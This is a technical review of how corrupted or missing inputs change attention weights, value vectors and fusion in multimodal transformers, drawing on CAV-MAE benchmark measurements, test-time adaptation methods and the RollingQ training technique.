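# How distribution shift affects attention and fusion in multimodal transformers

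## How multimodal transformers combine inputs and how those inputs change in use

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that combines two or more kinds of input, or modalities, through a mechanism called attention. It might combine video with sound, a common pairing, or an image with a written question. *MULTIBENCH++* (Xue, Han and colleagues, 2025) brings together 37 datasets, including some that pair satellite spectra with laser scans or hospital records with clinical notes. Developers train such a network on one collection of data and then run it on inputs that differ, for example when the weather changes, a lens goes out of focus or a microphone fails. This difference, called a distribution shift, can disrupt fusion, the step at which the network combines its modalities, even when only one modality has changed.

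In *Test-Time Adaptation Against Multi-Modal Reliability Bias*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to recognise human actions in ten-second YouTube clips from the picture and soundtrack together. It picked the right action out of 50 in 82.3% of clean test clips. When they added heavy artificial fog to the picture and left the sound alone, accuracy fell to 46.7%. A variant that scored picture and sound separately and averaged the results was 38.4% accurate. Some loss was inevitable, because the picture is the better guide to an action. But in their fog experiments the combined prediction was also less accurate than a prediction from a single modality.

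### Tokens, queries, keys and values

A transformer works on tokens, which are vectors that each represent one piece of the input. The action model above builds on CAV-MAE, an audio-visual network that Gong, Rouditchenko and colleagues described in *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder* (2022). CAV-MAE converts ten seconds of sound into a spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by time and frequency. It cuts the spectrogram into 512 square patches and a video frame into 196 patches. A linear projection then turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers.

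An attention layer computes three further vectors from each token by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is the raw score for that pair. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, so that they do not grow with that length. For each query, the softmax function then turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. Finally the layer adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

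**softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V**

Because softmax is exponential, a token whose scaled score is two points higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight.

In CAV-MAE's fusion layer, the audio and video tokens form one sequence of 708. The layer compares every token's query with every token's key, producing a 708 × 708 attention map. In *Attention Bootstrapping for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025) divide this map into four blocks according to which modality supplies the query and which the key. Two blocks contain self-attention within a modality, and two contain cross-attention between modalities. The table gives the mean attention weight per token pair that Yang and colleagues measured in each block on clean action clips, before any adaptation.

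| | Audio keys (512) | Video keys (196) |
|---|---|---|
| **Audio queries (512)** | Audio to audio: 0.00077 | Audio to video: 0.00309 |
| **Video queries (196)** | Video to audio: 0.00036 | Video to video: 0.00417 |

There are far more audio tokens than video tokens, so each mean has to be multiplied by the number of keys in its block to get the share of attention weight that goes to each modality. On average, audio tokens give about 39% of their weight to audio and 61% to video, while video tokens give 18% to audio and 82% to video. The model therefore gives video far more weight than its 28% share of the tokens, which suits a task about visible actions.

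Each row of attention weights sums to one, so weight that moves towards one modality must leave the other. Raw scores have no such constraint, and all four blocks can rise or fall together. Zhao and colleagues use raw scores for this reason, noting that the weights also depend on things like the number of tokens. Their "attention gap" is a difference between mean raw scores. A fall in raw cross-attention scores need not mean an equal fall in cross-attention weights. A token's contribution also depends on its value vector as well as its weight, and corruption changes both.

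### Where the modalities meet

**Late fusion** keeps the modalities separate until the end. In Yang and colleagues' version, each modality passes through twelve layers of its own, a classifier scores its averaged tokens, and the model takes the mean of the two sets of scores. Audio and video have equal weight in that mean, even when the camera is in fog. A modality with larger, more confident scores still has more influence on the result, but the design includes no check on whether that confidence is justified.

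**Joint attention** puts the tokens of both modalities into one sequence and lets them attend to each other, as in the map above. The split between modalities then depends on the input. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the joint model averaged 59.9% on action recognition across 15 kinds of severe video corruption, against 52.2% for late fusion. But on a second dataset, of everyday sounds, the joint model scored 16.8% with crowd noise in the audio, while late fusion scored 22.6%. Their table of results on clean data covers only the joint model, so some of the difference between the models may have been there before any corruption.

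A designer also has to choose the depth at which joint attention starts. Nagrani, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion*, varied this depth in a twelve-layer audio-visual transformer. In early fusion, the modalities mix from the first layer; in mid fusion, they mix after some separate layers; and in late fusion, they stay separate until the classifiers. Mid fusion worked best, with mixing starting after ten separate layers. The researchers attribute this to low-level features, such as edges in an image, having no particular corresponding sound. They also tried restricting the exchange between modalities to four shared "bottleneck" tokens. This matched or beat unrestricted attention at every depth they tried, with less computation. In audio-visual speech recognition, *Cross-Modal Bottleneck Fusion For Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026)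 also reports the best results from a middle depth.

CAV-MAE fuses its inputs near the late end of this range, with eleven layers that process each modality separately, followed by a single joint layer. Much of the evidence on how attention behaves under shift in audio-visual models therefore concerns one layer of one network, so it offers limited support for claims about multimodal transformers in general.

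**Separate cross-attention layers** take the queries from one modality and the keys and values from another. *Grandes Modelos de Linguagem Multimodais (MLLMs)* (2026), a Portuguese-language introduction to multimodal language models, describes designs that insert such layers between the layers of a language model, so that text tokens can query image features at each step of writing. The arithmetic differs from joint attention in a way that matters under shift. Here the softmax runs over image tokens only, so a text token's weights on the image sum to one whether the image is sharp or ruined. The layer can move weight from one part of the image to another, but it cannot move weight back to the text. Any protection has to come from the value vectors, or from the residual connection that carries the text token around the layer unchanged. (Nagrani and colleagues use "cross-attention" more loosely,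 for a layer in which each modality's queries meet the keys of both.)

**Language models that read image tokens** return to a single sequence. An image encoder produces vectors, a small projection converts them to the width the language model expects, and the model processes them alongside the text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as still the dominant approach to image understanding and cites Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 as examples. The number of image tokens varies widely. Versions of *PaliGemma* (2024), a three-billion-parameter model of this type, use 256, 1,024 or 4,096, depending on image size. Gemma 3 starts with 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

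These models do not always have all four blocks. A standard language model lets each token attend only to earlier ones, so if the image comes first, image tokens cannot attend to the text and one of the cross-attention blocks is empty. PaliGemma removes this restriction for the image and the prompt, so the task in the prompt can influence how the model processes the image.

**Image-text models with separate encoders**, such as CLIP and SigLIP, have no cross-attention. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and the model compares the two vectors. Gong and colleagues call such representations coordinated, as opposed to the joint representations that a fusion layer makes. The image vector is the same whatever the caption says. *Modeling Caption Diversity in Contrastive Vision-Language Pretraining* (2024) changes this by adding a step that mixes 64 learned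 image tokens according to the text. In an unmodified CLIP or SigLIP, blur in the picture can change self-attention inside the image encoder and alter the image vector, but there is no attention between modalities for it to affect. These encoders also matter for the other designs, because PaliGemma and many similar models take their image tokens from one.

Papers use "early fusion" and "late fusion" inconsistently. An and colleagues class LLaVA, which feeds projected CLIP features to a language model, as late fusion, while *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025) and *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) class it as early fusion. LLaVA merges its modalities after the image encoder has finished but before the language model has begun, so the label depends on which of the two is the reference point. Yang and colleagues and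 Nagrani and colleagues reserve "late fusion" for models that combine separate predictions, which is the clearer use.

### How the inputs change

*Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of modality shift. In a reliability shift, the modality is present but degraded by noise, blur or environmental interference. In an availability shift, it is missing for some inputs because a sensor has failed, a transmission has dropped out or privacy rules forbid its use.

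Corrupted and missing inputs put different demands on a fusion layer. Fogged video still yields 196 tokens, and the layer has to give them some weight. When the video is missing and yields no tokens, a joint layer can still run on the audio alone. However, audio tokens that previously placed 61% of their attention weight on video must now place all of it on audio, and the classifier receives a mixture unlike any in its training on paired clips. Li and colleagues estimate the missing fused representation from the remaining modality.

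Other shifts leave every sensor working. Huo (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World*, distinguishes robustness to missing modalities from robustness to new combinations of familiar concepts. A model that has learned from pictures of wet dogs and dry cats may fail on a clear picture of a wet cat. The task can also change, as when a model tuned on questions about photographs is asked about a chart. Neither modality has become less reliable in these cases, so methods that look for a damaged modality and reduce its influence do not apply.

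The number of modalities a shift affects matters as much as its type. When fog degrades the images but not the audio, the two differ in how much useful information they carry. Yang and colleagues call this gap reliability bias, and they address it by making the model rely more on the undamaged modality. This works less well when both are damaged. A storm can blur a camera's images and fill a microphone's recording with wind noise, and such correlated corruptions leave no clean modality to rely on. Wang, Lyu and Ding (2025), in *Partition-Then-Adapt*, report that existing methods concentrate on shifts in a single modality and often fail when several shift together. Li and Feng, in *Bridging Modalities via Progressive Re-alignment for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation*, add that modalities usually shift by different amounts. The changes within each modality then become hard to separate from the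 mismatch in meaning between modalities.

### Test-time adaptation

One response to a shift is to keep updating the model during use. In test-time adaptation, a trained network (the source model) adjusts some of its parameters as unlabelled test data arrive, without access to the original training data. In the setting Li and colleagues study, the data arrive in small batches and the model keeps its changes from one batch to the next, so a bad update can harm later predictions. *Smoothing the Shift* (2025) distinguishes test-time adaptation from test-time training, which prepares for adaptation by adding an extra objective to the original training. Test-time adaptation in the strict sense works on a model that someone else has already trained.

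Without labels, the method needs some other signal to improve. *Tent* (2020) supplied the most widely copied one, the entropy of the model's own predictions:

**H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)**

Here p(c) is the probability the model gives to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when one class dominates. With two classes, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33. Entropy minimisation changes the model's parameters to lower entropy, which makes the model more confident. Tent changes only the parameters in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers.

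The formula's weakness is that it has no term for whether predictions are correct. *MM-TTA* (2022), the first attempt at multimodal test-time adaptation for labelling 3D scenes, warned that sharpening predictions may reinforce wrong ones and may not bring the modalities into agreement. In the fog example, more than half of the initial predictions are wrong, so sharpening could reinforce many errors.

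### The common test bed

Yang and colleagues also built the two benchmarks that provide the evidence for several later audio-visual methods, and chose CAV-MAE as the network to test. Gong and colleagues had pretrained CAV-MAE without labels by hiding 75% of the patches in each modality. The network learned both to reconstruct the hidden patches and to give matching sound and pictures more similar vectors than mismatched ones. For the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues added a classifier and fine-tuned the network once on each of two datasets.

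Kinetics50 consists of 50 classes drawn at random from the 400 in Kinetics, a collection of human actions, with 29,204 clips for training. VGGSound covers 309 classes of everyday sound events, in clips where the source of the sound is visible. Yang and colleagues left the training sets clean and corrupted the test sets, and the suffix "-C" marks the corrupted versions. They applied 15 corruptions to the video:

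- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The six audio corruptions are Gaussian noise and the sounds of traffic, crowds, rain, thunder and wind. Each corruption has five levels of severity, and each test corrupts one modality and leaves the other clean.

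| | Kinetics50-C | VGGSound-C |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 50 | 309 |
| Test clips | 2,466 | 14,046 |
| More informative modality | Video | Audio |
| Accuracy on clean clips | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| Mean accuracy, video corrupted (severity 5) | 59.9% | 56.0% |
| Mean accuracy, audio corrupted (severity 5) | 69.3% | 25.6% |

Yang and colleagues report these accuracies for the source model with joint attention. Accuracy on each dataset falls most when the corruption affects its more informative modality. The two datasets are useful together because a method that simply favours video would do well on one and badly on the other. Severity matters a great deal for some corruptions. Under fog, accuracy on Kinetics50-C is 69.5% at level three and 46.7% at level five. The effect of audio severity on Kinetics50-C is harder to judge because the published source-model accuracies for rain, thunder and wind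 are identical at levels three and five, which looks like a copying error.

Two features of CAV-MAE limit what the benchmarks can show. First, its video input is a set of still frames. Gong and colleagues sample ten frames from each clip, train on one chosen at random, and at test time average the predictions from all ten. The network receives no motion information, so the video corruptions are in effect image corruptions. Second, each frame is paired with the full ten-second soundtrack. *CAV-MAE Sync* (2025) later addressed this mismatch by matching shorter stretches of audio to individual frames.

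Which modality is more informative depends partly on the network as well as the data. On VGGSound, CAV-MAE reached 59.5% when fine-tuned on audio alone, 47.0% on video alone and 65.5% on both. Nagrani and colleagues' transformer, which takes in eight frames at a time and starts from weights trained on labelled images, reached 52.3% from audio and 51.2% from video on the same dataset, and they judged the two modalities equally strong. A better visual encoder might therefore reduce the harm done by the same noise on the soundtrack and change the best balance of attention between the modalities.

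## How corrupted inputs change attention within and between modalities

Fog in a video changes the attention weights in a fusion layer and damages the values they are applied to. Most measurements of attention under distribution shift cover only the weights. The two effects are easiest to separate in CAV-MAE, where audio and video are combined only in the last layer.

### From damaged frames to raw scores

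If fog corrupts the video but the audio is clean, the 512 audio tokens that enter the joint layer are exactly the same as they would be without the fog, because no audio token has yet attended to a video token. All 196 video tokens can change, even when the corruption starts in one corner of a frame, because eleven layers of self-attention can spread its effects to the other video tokens.

Let q and k denote a query and a key in the joint layer, and let δq and δk denote the changes that fog makes to a video token's query and key. Expanding the products gives the new raw score in each block.

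| Block | Raw score after the video is corrupted |
|---|---|
| Audio query, audio key | q·k (unchanged) |
| Audio query, video key | q·k + q·δk |
| Video query, audio key | q·k + δq·k |
| Video query, video key | q·k + q·δk + δq·k + δq·δk |

Zhao and colleagues expect corrupted video to change video-to-video scores less than video-to-audio scores, even though video-to-video scores pick up the most extra terms. In their account, the damaged video tokens scatter slightly more among themselves but mainly drift together, away from the audio tokens. They therefore stay similar to one another, and their scores with each other fall a little while their scores with audio fall sharply. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a dot product measures alignment, not distance, and the learned query and key matrices can shrink or magnify any drift.

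### From raw scores to attention weights

Softmax weights depend only on the differences among a query's scores. If an audio query has a scaled score of 1 with each of two audio keys and two video keys, each modality gets 50% of the weight. If a corruption lowers both video scores to 0, video's share drops to 2/(2e + 2), or 26.9%. If all four scores fall to 0, video's share stays at 50%, even though the video scores have fallen by the same amount.

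Video's share of attention also depends on the number of tokens. With four video keys scoring 0 instead of two, its share is 4/(2e + 4), or 42.4%, although each video token gets less weight than before. With CAV-MAE's 512 audio keys scoring 1 and 196 video keys scoring 0, video's share is 12.3%.

Yang and colleagues also measured the unadapted action-recognition model's mean weights with fog on the video and with traffic noise on the audio. The table shows the share of weight on video, calculated from these means, next to the clean figures.

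| Input | Audio queries: share on video | Video queries: share on video |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61% | 82% |
| Fog on the video | 52% | 78% |
| Traffic noise on the audio | 59% | 80% |

In fog, both kinds of query move weight from the damaged video to the clean audio. Under traffic noise (last row), the audio is damaged, but both kinds of query still move weight towards it, by about two percentage points. So the trained layer has no general tendency to turn away from whichever modality is worse.

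The unchanged blocks help explain these changes. Fog leaves the audio-to-audio scores unchanged, so audio gains weight from audio queries only because the video keys score lower. The ratio of video weight to audio weight falls by 30%, the same effect as lowering every video key's scaled score by about 0.36. Traffic noise leaves the video-to-video scores unchanged, yet video queries give more weight to audio. Either the noisy audio keys' average score rose, or their scores spread out and the exponential in softmax magnified the highest. Cross-attention weights from video to audio rise under both corruptions, so cross-attention does not always fall under shift, even in this one layer.

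Other networks respond differently. *Cross-Modal Bottleneck Fusion For Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* uses attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of successive layers to estimate how much each input contributes to each output. As the audio gets noisier, video contributes more to the audio representations. This is desirable when a speaker's lips are visible and the voice is hard to hear, and the opposite of what CAV-MAE's audio queries do in traffic noise. Similarly, in visual question answering, *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) reports that text tokens attend more to image tokens under shift.

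A missing modality can also attract attention if the system replaces it with zeros, because a score of zero still gets a positive weight in the softmax (e⁰ = 1). Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that described the attention gap, tested this in *MERP* on emotion recognition from text, faces and voices. They trained a six-layer joint transformer on complete inputs and then replaced one of the three streams with zeros. The empty tokens received 1.05 times their proportional share of attention in the first layer and 1.24 times in the sixth. If each stream has 60 tokens, as in the paper's main experiments, the empty stream gets about 41% of the attention in the sixth layer instead of 33%. The paper also reports a ratio of 1.60 with two streams removed, but the ratio cannot exceed 1.5 when the streams are equally long, so either that figure is wrong or the diagnostic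 used streams of different lengths.

### Damage carried by the values

Now suppose the weights stayed exactly as they were in clear weather. The output would still change, because the layer builds it from the values of fogged tokens. Bahaduri, Talaoubrid and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Attention*, worked out a simple version of this case. They add random noise with variance σ² to every number in the tokens that supply the values, and they hold the attention weights aᵢ fixed. If the value matrix preserves lengths, the expected squared error in the output is

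**σ²d Σ aᵢ²**

where d is here the length of a token vector. When one token takes all the weight, the error is σ²d. When n tokens share the weight equally, it is σ²d/n. Attention cannot recognise the noise and remove it, but spreading the weight over many tokens averages some of it out.

The averaging reduces the error only if the noise differs from token to token. Fog lightens the whole frame, and the encoder then mixes the patches for eleven layers, so the errors in different video tokens are probably similar. In the extreme case, where every video value shifts by the same vector, nothing cancels and the output shifts by that vector multiplied by video's share of the attention weight. According to Yang and colleagues' figures, that share averages 66% on clean clips and 59% in fog across all 708 queries. The drop in video's share would then reduce the shift in the output by only about a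 tenth.

Averaging can also dilute the signal. Bahaduri and colleagues calculate that the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/σ² however sharp or flat the attention is, so noise exceeds signal once σ passes 1. They assume that the clean values are unrelated to one another, which makes the signal shrink as fast as the noise. But image patches are often related. If thirty patches show parts of the same bicycle, averaging them keeps what they have in common and improves the ratio.

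The residual connection also carries each token's own vector around the attention step, regardless of the attention weights. The classifier then uses the average of all the output tokens, 28% of which began as video. Fogged content would therefore reach the classifier even if a layer gave fogged video no attention weight.

Yang and colleagues updated different parts of the joint layer on unlabelled corrupted clips from Kinetics50-C, which gives a rough idea of how much each route matters.

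| Part updated | Accuracy in fog | Accuracy in traffic noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 65.5% |
| Queries and keys | 51.7% | 68.8% |
| Values | 53.6% | 67.2% |
| Queries, keys and values | 57.4% | 69.0% |

In fog, changing the values helped more than changing the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights. In traffic noise, changing the queries and keys helped more. These results suggest that misplaced attention is not the only cause of the loss in fog. They don't show exactly how much of the loss comes from the weights and how much from the values, because new values can compensate for poor weights and the query-and-key version has twice as many parameters to adjust.

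### The attention gap

Zhao and colleagues looked at raw scores instead of weights. They summarise each block of the attention map as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a variance σ² calculated from all the raw scores in the block. Writing A2V for audio queries with video keys, and so on, they define the attention gap for video keys as

**μ(V2V) − μ(A2V)**

The corresponding gap for audio keys is μ(A2A) − μ(V2A). A large gap means a modality's keys match queries from their own modality much better than queries from the other.

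To test how shift affects the gap, they applied defocus blur and zoom blur to the video at increasing severity. As the blur got worse, the gap generally grew and accuracy fell. They concluded that shift disturbs the relations between modalities more than those within them, and that this hinders fusion.

The pattern fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, because severity drives both quantities. Anything else that changes steadily with blur, such as edge sharpness, would also track accuracy. It is also hard to generalize from two kinds of blur on one modality to noise, weather or damaged audio. Defocus and zoom blur are among the four mildest of the 15 video corruptions on Kinetics50-C, and the unadapted model still classifies about two-thirds of clips correctly under each at the highest severity. A causal test would have to change the gap while keeping the corruption the same.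 Zhao and colleagues' adaptation method comes closer by raising cross-attention scores on corrupted clips, but it also retrains the values.

The measure itself also has a problem, because the gap compares two kinds of query on the same keys, whereas softmax compares different keys for the same query. Suppose video queries give video keys a scaled score of 1 and audio queries give them 0, so the gap is 1 in scaled units. With this same gap and equal numbers of video and audio keys, video gets 26.9% of the audio queries' weight if those queries give audio keys a score of 1, but 73.1% if they give audio keys a score of −1.

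Adding the two gaps together partly solves this, because the terms can be rearranged:

**[μ(V2V) − μ(A2V)] + [μ(A2A) − μ(V2A)] = [μ(V2V) − μ(V2A)] + [μ(A2A) − μ(A2V)]**

Each bracket on the right compares two sets of keys for the same kind of query, as softmax does. The sum therefore measures how strongly queries favour their own modality overall, but not how that preference divides between audio and video queries. In CAV-MAE the division is very uneven. Even in fog, an audio query gives the average video token 2.8 times the weight it gives the average audio token.

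Means also leave out the spread. If the raw scores that a query gives to a block follow a Gaussian distribution, the block's total weight is roughly proportional to

**N exp(μ/√d + σ²/2d)**

where N is the number of keys in the block and d is again the length of a query or key. With d = 64, widening the standard deviation of the raw scores from 8 to 9 adds as much weight as raising their mean by about 1. A corruption that scatters the scores can therefore draw weight towards the damaged tokens without raising their average. This could be what happens to noisy audio in the traffic test.

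### How much a gap of one changes the weights

In fog, without the loss that Zhao and colleagues use to raise cross-attention, the gap was 1.02 for video keys and 0.98 for audio keys. The effect of a gap that size depends on softmax, which is applied after the raw scores are divided by √d. Zhao and colleagues describe d as the dimension of the tokens, which would be 768 in CAV-MAE. But CAV-MAE's layers use multi-head attention, which splits the queries and keys into parts and calculates attention separately for each part, or head. Gong and colleagues use 12 heads, so each works with vectors of 768/12 = 64 numbers and divides its scores by √64 = 8.

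A raw gap of 1.02 is therefore a scaled gap of about 0.13. Suppose a change to the layer raised all of the audio queries' scores for video by the full 1.02 and left their scores for audio unchanged. In fog, these queries put 52% of their weight on video before the change. The table shows what that share would be afterward, under this and two other readings of the 1.02 figure.

| Reading of the 1.02 gap | Change in scaled score | Video-to-audio weight ratio | New share on video |
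|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, heads of length 64 | 0.13 | × 1.14 | 55% |
| Raw score, one head of length 768 | 0.04 | × 1.04 | 53% |
| Already scaled | 1.02 | × 2.77 | 75% |

Under the interpretation that fits both the definition and the network, closing the whole gap moves about three percentage points of weight, whereas fog had moved about nine in the opposite direction. The effect is modest, and much smaller than a reader might expect if they assumed that the 1.02 went straight into softmax.

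Averaging over heads could hide a larger effect in a few of them. If two of the 12 heads had raw gaps of about 6 and the rest had none, the mean would still be about 1, but closing the gap would more than double the ratio of video to audio weight in those two heads. A breakdown by head would show whether the gap is concentrated in this way.

The gap is a difference between blocks in fog, so it does not measure how far the scores fell from clear weather. If fog lowered all the video scores equally, the drop of 0.36 in scaled score that Yang and colleagues' weights imply would be about 2.9 in raw score, nearly three times the gap. The two numbers do not conflict, because the video-to-video scores may have fallen as well.

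A wider gap may help when fog has hidden most of the picture, because lower scores for video keys move attention weight towards the soundtrack, which may be more informative. Whether it does help depends on how much useful information the damaged video still contains, and attention scores alone do not measure that.

### The flattening hypothesis

In *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose that distribution shift shrinks the differences between attention scores, so softmax spreads the weight more evenly and the useful tokens no longer stand out. For example, if four keys have scaled scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first gets 71% of the weight. Halving every score keeps the keys in the same order but lowers the first key's share to 48%, so the other three together get more than half.

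The evidence comes from models that predict the next link in a stream of interactions, such as trades or votes between countries. Each token represents an earlier interaction. Across nine datasets, three transformers did worse the more the test period differed from the training period, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.93. Removing well-connected or long-standing neighbours from the input usually hurt performance more than removing the same number at random, so those neighbours carried information that the models could have used.

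The researchers then trained versions of the three models with differential attention, which calculates two attention maps and subtracts a multiple of one from the other to cancel the weight they have in common. One model's average precision rose by 24 points on UN Trade and 26 on UN Vote, two of the three most shifted datasets, and barely changed on the least shifted ones.

These large gains show that the form of attention matters on the shifted datasets. The evidence that shift flattened the attention is much weaker. The main experiments compare standard with differential attention, not the same model before and after a shift. Under standard attention, the two datasets with the most shift, UN Vote and US Legis., have the lowest attention entropy of the nine, meaning the most concentrated weights. This is the opposite of what one would expect if shift flattened attention, though it does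 not refute the hypothesis, because the datasets differ in other ways. Differential attention does have lower entropy, but the subtraction leaves some weights negative, and Zhang and colleagues set those to zero before calculating it, which can lower the entropy by itself. On US Legis., precision rose by 11 points while the share of attention on the important neighbours rose only from 77.7% to 78.0%, so better focus on those neighbours can hardly explain the gain there.

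The audio-visual measurements can partly test this hypothesis. If attention in CAV-MAE were completely flat, video would get 28% of the weight, its share of the tokens. All four changes that Yang and colleagues recorded, under fog and under traffic noise, moved towards that figure. Flattening would explain why noisy audio gains weight, because there are more audio tokens than video tokens. But four block averages cannot rule out other explanations. They do not show whether the extra weight went to all 512 audio tokens or to a handful.

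The evidence is no clearer when both modalities are corrupted. In *AVROBUSTBENCH*, Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) corrupted the sound and the picture together, and CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound fell from 65.5% to an average of 35.5%. They attribute the drop to "drastically weakened" cross-attention but do not compare clean and corrupted weights. They report a mean audio-to-video weight of 0.00131 at the start of an adaptation run with Gaussian noise in both modalities. At that weight, 26% of the audio queries' attention goes to video, close to the share under uniform attention. The share might be just as low on clean clips, because sound is the better guide on VGGSound.

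Studies of multimodal language models have measured how spread out attention is, but for other purposes. *DICA* (2026) suggests that sudden jumps in the entropy of visual attention may precede hallucinated content in LLaVA-1.5, whereas *C³PO* (2026) finds that a more even split of attention between modalities was associated with correct answers in five of six comparisons. Flatter attention may even help in some cases because, according to Bahaduri and colleagues' formula, it averages out independent noise in the values. It does the most harm when the useful information is concentrated in a few tokens.

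A direct test would calculate the entropy of each query's attention weights on the same clips with and without corruption, separately for audio and video keys. Because attention can spread more widely over 512 tokens than over 196, the test would also need to adjust for the number of tokens, as *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) does when it compares attention across modalities.

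## How training makes attention favour one modality

In traffic noise, the action model's fusion layer moved attention weight towards the noisy soundtrack. Its training clips were clean, so the layer could learn which modality usually helps without learning to detect whether a particular soundtrack was usable. Ni, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *RollingQ* that ordinary training also builds a preference for one modality, which persists even when that modality carries no information.

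One study compared two ways of combining video and audio on Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of 31 human actions. The first, fixed fusion, concatenates the features of the two modalities and passes them to a classifier, which treats each modality the same way in every clip. The second uses an attention layer, which can weight the modalities differently from clip to clip. Fixed fusion scored 68.0% and attention scored 67.0%. The one-point difference is too small to show that fixed fusion is better, especially without a reported spread over repeated runs, but the attention layer's extra flexibility brought no measured gain. When the researchers replaced the soundtrack with Gaussian noise, the attention layer still gave audio far more weight than video.

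### The feedback loop

The classifier in these experiments receives only the output of the class token, an extra learned vector, so only that token's query matters. Because there is only one attention layer, this query is the same for every clip, and attention can adjust to a particular clip only through the keys. In CAV-MAE, by contrast, all 708 tokens supply queries and the classifier averages their outputs.

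The class token starts as random numbers with a mean of zero, so the expected attention score is zero for both modalities. They get similar weight, although a single run may slightly favour one at first. Then one modality, say audio, yields useful features sooner. The model can lower its loss by aligning the query and the audio keys, which raises audio's scores and, through the softmax, reduces video's weight.

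This affects how fast each encoder learns. Suppose there is just one token per modality, and audio gets a share w of the weight. The layer's output is

**h = w·vₐ + (1 − w)·vᵥ**

where vₐ and vᵥ are the audio and video values. During training, the gradient that reaches the audio encoder through its value is multiplied by w, and the gradient that reaches the video encoder is multiplied by 1 − w. At w = 0.8, audio gets four times as much. Its features improve faster, which attracts still more attention.

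A gradient also flows back through the keys, and this is how the model could learn to rebalance attention. In the two-token case, its size is proportional to w(1 − w) for both modalities, so it shrinks as attention becomes more uneven. The factor w(1 − w) is 0.25 when the weights are even, 0.16 at w = 0.8 and 0.05 at w = 0.95.

Ni and colleagues measured the encoders' gradients on Kinetics-Sounds and on CREMA-D, a set of short clips of actors expressing emotions. On both datasets, the audio encoder's gradient rose in the middle of training, as attention to audio increased, and stayed above the video encoder's for the rest of training. The loop would produce this pattern, but the gradient and the attention could also both rise simply because audio is easier to learn from.

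Training can favour the less accurate modality. On Kinetics-Sounds, networks trained on a single modality reached 57.0% accuracy from video and 53.9% from audio, yet the network trained on both favoured audio. Learning speed seems to have mattered more than eventual accuracy. With attention to one modality blocked, the combined network scored 46.6% from audio and 40.3% from video, about 7 and 17 points below the respective single-modality networks. Some loss was likely because blocking a modality gives the classifier unfamiliar input, but the much larger loss for video is consistent with an under-trained video encoder.

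In Ni and colleagues' experiments, attention responded when the audio was noise, but not enough to stop favouring audio over video. The correlation between the attention scores and whether the audio was noise was 0.44 on Kinetics-Sounds and 0.52 on CREMA-D, so their description of attention's ability to adapt as "deactivated" is too strong. The keys computed from noise landed at the edge of the cluster of audio keys, where they were still closer to the query's direction than the video keys were.

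The loop also depends on where fusion happens. In a four-layer network on CREMA-D, gradients and attention became more even across modalities as fusion started earlier. This explanation therefore applies better to networks that fuse late, such as CAV-MAE, than to those that mix modalities from the first layers.

### Rotating the query

RollingQ breaks the loop by turning the query towards the neglected modality at the end of each training epoch (one pass through the training data).

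1. It averages the audio keys, the video keys and the query over the last batch. It then calculates the attention imbalance rate, **AIR = E[cos θₐ − cos θᵥ]**, where θₐ and θᵥ are the angles between the query and the mean audio and video keys. The rate runs from −2 to 2, and a positive value means the query favours audio.
2. If the size of AIR is below a chosen threshold, training carries on unchanged. Otherwise the algorithm sets a mixing weight, **α = ½[1 + tanh(−ρ·AIR)]**, where ρ is a positive constant.
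3. It builds an anchor, **b = ‖q̄‖·[α·uₐ + (1 − α)·uᵥ]**. Here q̄ is the mean query, and uₐ and uᵥ are vectors of length one that point along the mean audio and video keys.
4. It finds a rotation matrix R that turns q̄ towards b, and from then on uses **qR** in place of q.

With ρ = 1 and an AIR of 0.5 in favour of audio, α is 0.27, so the anchor is 27% audio direction and 73% video direction. The anchor is shorter than the query unless the two mean keys point the same way, although Ni and colleagues treat the lengths as equal. Because a rotation cannot change length, R can then match only the anchor's direction.

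The rotation stays fixed, but training continues to update the query it is applied to. On Kinetics-Sounds, attention to audio dropped after each rotation and later rose again, by which time the video encoder had received larger gradients for a while. Frequent rotations made training unstable, so the researchers allowed at most three on Kinetics-Sounds and one on each of the other datasets.

| | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | CMU-MOSEI |
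|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fusion | 49.3% | 68.0% | 62.8% |
| One attention layer | 48.8% | 67.0% | 62.7% |
| One attention layer with RollingQ | 51.9% | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Bottleneck tokens (two fusion layers) | 51.5% | 72.2% | 63.0% |

CMU-MOSEI is a sentiment dataset, used here with video and text. RollingQ's gains are modest and vary with the set-up. On CREMA-D, the gain was 3.1 points with batches of 64 clips and 0.7 with batches of 256. On Kinetics-Sounds, the bottleneck design of Nagrani and colleagues outperformed RollingQ but used nearly twice as many parameters. Deepening the encoders from four layers to six raised the plain attention model's score by 6.6 points, far more than RollingQ's rotation did.

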